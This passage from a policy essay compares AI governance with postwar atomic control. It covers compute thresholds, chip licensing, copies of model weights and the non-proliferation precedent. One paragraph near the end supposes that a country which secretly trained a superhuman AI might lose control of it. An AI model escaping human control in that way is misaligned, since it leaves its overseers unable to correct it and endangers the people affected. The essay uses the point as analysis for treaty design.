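The export controls had limited success. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly cost under $6 million to train. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. NIPP believes that DeepSeek almost certainly trained the model on the outputs of Western ones. If so, a country could make up for some of the chips it lacks by training on the outputs of models it can already use.

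### Chips compared with uranium

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that governance on the nuclear pattern may suit AI if AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. If AI is dangerous but accessible, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model. Advanced chips are suited to monitoring in some respects, because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, but they are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation.

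The bigger difference is that a violator needs less computation for a given AI capability as developers find better methods, while the IAEA has used the same measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb for decades.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed evidence about how much computing it uses to train its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing needs, as the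 Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

A rough calculation shows what that means for an inspector. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. In 100 days, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. The table assumes that a model needs 10²⁶ operations today and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, which is an invented rate.

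| | Operations needed | H100 chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

A site with 29,000 of these chips might draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. A site with 1,100 would draw about 1.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. The smaller site would be much easier to hide than the enrichment processes Groves discussed in 1946.

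On the forum LessWrong the next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figures "really bad news" for treaties that rely on verifying computing power. One such scheme, Plan A, would publish improvements in algorithms, assuming that inspectors were monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If small groups of chips are enough, publication would help hidden projects. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. He supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that recent improvements had cut this to a third. A hidden project would then still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

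Nesov read the statement more carefully, but his numbers are guesses. Even if they are right, a treaty would have only a little more time, because the requirement would keep falling unless researchers stopped finding better methods.

Limits on research might slow that fall. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for restricting the computing power companies use for research. In the model he uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. If a treaty cut research computing to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35 per cent of its former speed. A developer would need between six and seven times as much labour to make up the difference. AI systems could supply some of that labour, but they also need chips.

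Secret projects may also gain less from new methods than large companies do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, one method makes training only 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times more efficient at 10²⁵. That would hamper a very small project, but a secret project at 10²⁵ operations would probably get most of the benefit.

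The figures therefore weaken the case for limiting single training runs more than the case for limiting a country's total supply of chips. Even a total limit has to define what it is meant to prevent, which is difficult, as Pachocki's proposal shows. He suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Radar Digital reports that three of Anthropic's older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. The difference came from later training. A rule that limited only the loss would have treated all three alike, and Kaplan warned that it might push developers to do more of the later training, which has its own risks.

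AI has no danger signal as clear as a uranium mine, so an agency would need to test models for dangerous abilities, and governments could dispute the results.

### Copies, companies and money

Careful accounting may reveal a theft of enriched uranium because the owner has less of it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so no authority could now collect every copy. Enforcement has to come before a dangerous model is released or stolen, whereas a government that seized an atomic plant in 1946 would have given others about a year's warning.

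The ability to copy models also weakens the idea of a strategic balance. Suppose three countries each host one of an international agency's data centres, and every centre holds the same advanced model. A country that seized its centre could use the model the same day. The others could do the same, so the seizure might bring no lasting lead, but they would have no time to stop it with conventional forces. A fourth country without a centre could also use the model if it obtained the weights and had enough chips to run them.

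Governments built the first atomic bombs, while companies have built nearly all the leading AI models. Chesterman cites a Stanford count of dozens of significant models by 2022, all but three of them released by industry. He sees power moving from governments to technology companies, whose lawyers often outmatch the state's. But a company is much easier to compel than a great power, because a government can send police to the company's offices and prosecute its managers. Even so, Padilla Nervo's objection that a state will not prosecute itself applies, because a government that wants a forbidden model will protect the company building it.

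Limits on AI would also cost more than limits on atomic energy in 1946, when its economic value was uncertain. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies and voters with that much money at stake will resist a ban more strongly than anyone resisted a ban on privately owned atomic bombs.

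Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little military value once a country can survive an attack and destroy the attacker, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The superpowers could accept limits on warheads partly because each already had enough, but neither the United States nor China has reason to think its AI is capable enough.

### Limits inside the chips

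Some researchers want to build part of a treaty's enforcement into the chips. A chip could report its location, for example, or stop working unless it received a new digital licence. Denatured reactor fuel, a similar idea from 1946, would only have delayed a violator.

Licences would also give other countries only a limited time to respond. Suppose a government seizes a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips just after their licences have been renewed. At the earlier rate, the chips can complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a monthly licence would expire just after the training run finished. A weekly licence would stop that run but leave time for two runs of 10²⁵ operations. As training methods improve, licences would have to become shorter, and hospitals and banks that use the same chips would come to depend on whoever issues the licences.

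Deciding who issues the licences revives the argument over the veto. If Washington alone renewed them, China would see the system as a way to keep it behind. If every chip needed approval from both governments, each could shut down the other's data centres. If approval from either was enough, neither could restrain the other.

Requiring both approvals has one advantage over a vote to punish. The penalty takes effect unless the powers agree to prevent it, as with the reversed veto in the Iran deal, and nobody has to assemble an army. But China would have to trust that American chips contained no hidden means of spying or sabotage. Jeffrey Ding's work on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, as summarised by Hatz, found that sharing the more complex systems required close technical cooperation and much trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Engineers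 in either country might also learn to remove the lock, and older chips without locks would keep working for years.

Hardware limits could reduce the amount of force a treaty needs, particularly against companies and countries that import all their chips. A great power that can make its own chips could still leave the treaty, and the other members would then have to choose between accepting its departure and fighting, as they would have under the postwar plans for atomic control.

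### How AI could end differently

The best precedent for optimism is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected as many as eight more countries to have nuclear weapons by 1973. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union responded by tacitly cooperating to limit the spread of these weapons. Washington and Beijing could do the same if cheap methods let many countries or criminal groups train dangerous models. The two governments' control of chips and data centres would give them considerable leverage. Progress in algorithms makes violations harder to detect, but it would also give both governments a stronger reason to cooperate.

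Norms might also help to limit AI. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with helping to stigmatise nuclear weapons and argues for similar moral pressure against dangerous AI. Such pressure would matter most to companies and scientists who care about their reputations.

Relations between the leading powers may also be less hostile than they were in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and have less incompatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union did. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI has sharpened since then, but the two countries still trade and their scientists read each other's work.

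The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is that violating limits on AI could endanger the violator itself. A country that secretly trained a superhuman AI might lose control of it, whereas one that secretly built a bomb in 1946 would have gained a weapon it could control. If a country's leaders believed they might lose control of an AI, they would have a reason to stop even when nobody could punish them.

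The more a government hopes to gain by breaking an AI treaty, the more strongly it must believe in the danger before it will comply. Suppose it values winning the AI race at 100, losing control of its AI at minus 1,000, and keeping the treaty at 0. Breaking the treaty looks attractive if the chance of losing control is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. At 20 per cent, the government would keep the treaty without any outside threat. It might accept a higher risk if it thought its rival was about to win.

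An enforcement force would be much less necessary if governments agreed on the risk, but they do not. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, yet Stalin does not seem to have been very frightened of the bomb or of an arms race. The dangers of AI are harder to see, and the evidence for them depends more on theory. A serious accident could change that quickly, if people survived it and agreed on the cause.

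### Predicting from so few cases

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the atomic negotiations are almost a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They also had much better evidence about American decisions than about Soviet ones.

The count of past failures proves little by itself, because the odds it implies depend almost entirely on how one counts attempts. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if nothing else is known about the odds and an event has happened s times in n attempts, the chance that it will happen next time is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Counting 1944–1945, 1946–1948, 1961–1962 and 1992–1994 as four failed attempts to create an international force gives a one-in-six chance of success next time. But the later diplomats knew about the earlier failures, and if all four attempts are treated as one episode, the chance is one in three. If every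 year from 1946 to 2026 counts as a separate attempt, it falls to about 1 per cent.

The reasons behind each prediction therefore matter more than the number of cases. Great powers are predicted to refuse an independent force because a force able to defeat one of them could threaten all of them. That problem is not specific to atomic weapons, and AI would probably make such a force more frightening. The prediction that inspection will come before penalties is weaker, because it describes the order in which governments happened to accept them after 1957. A frightening accident could lead governments to shut down data centres first and arrange inspections afterwards.
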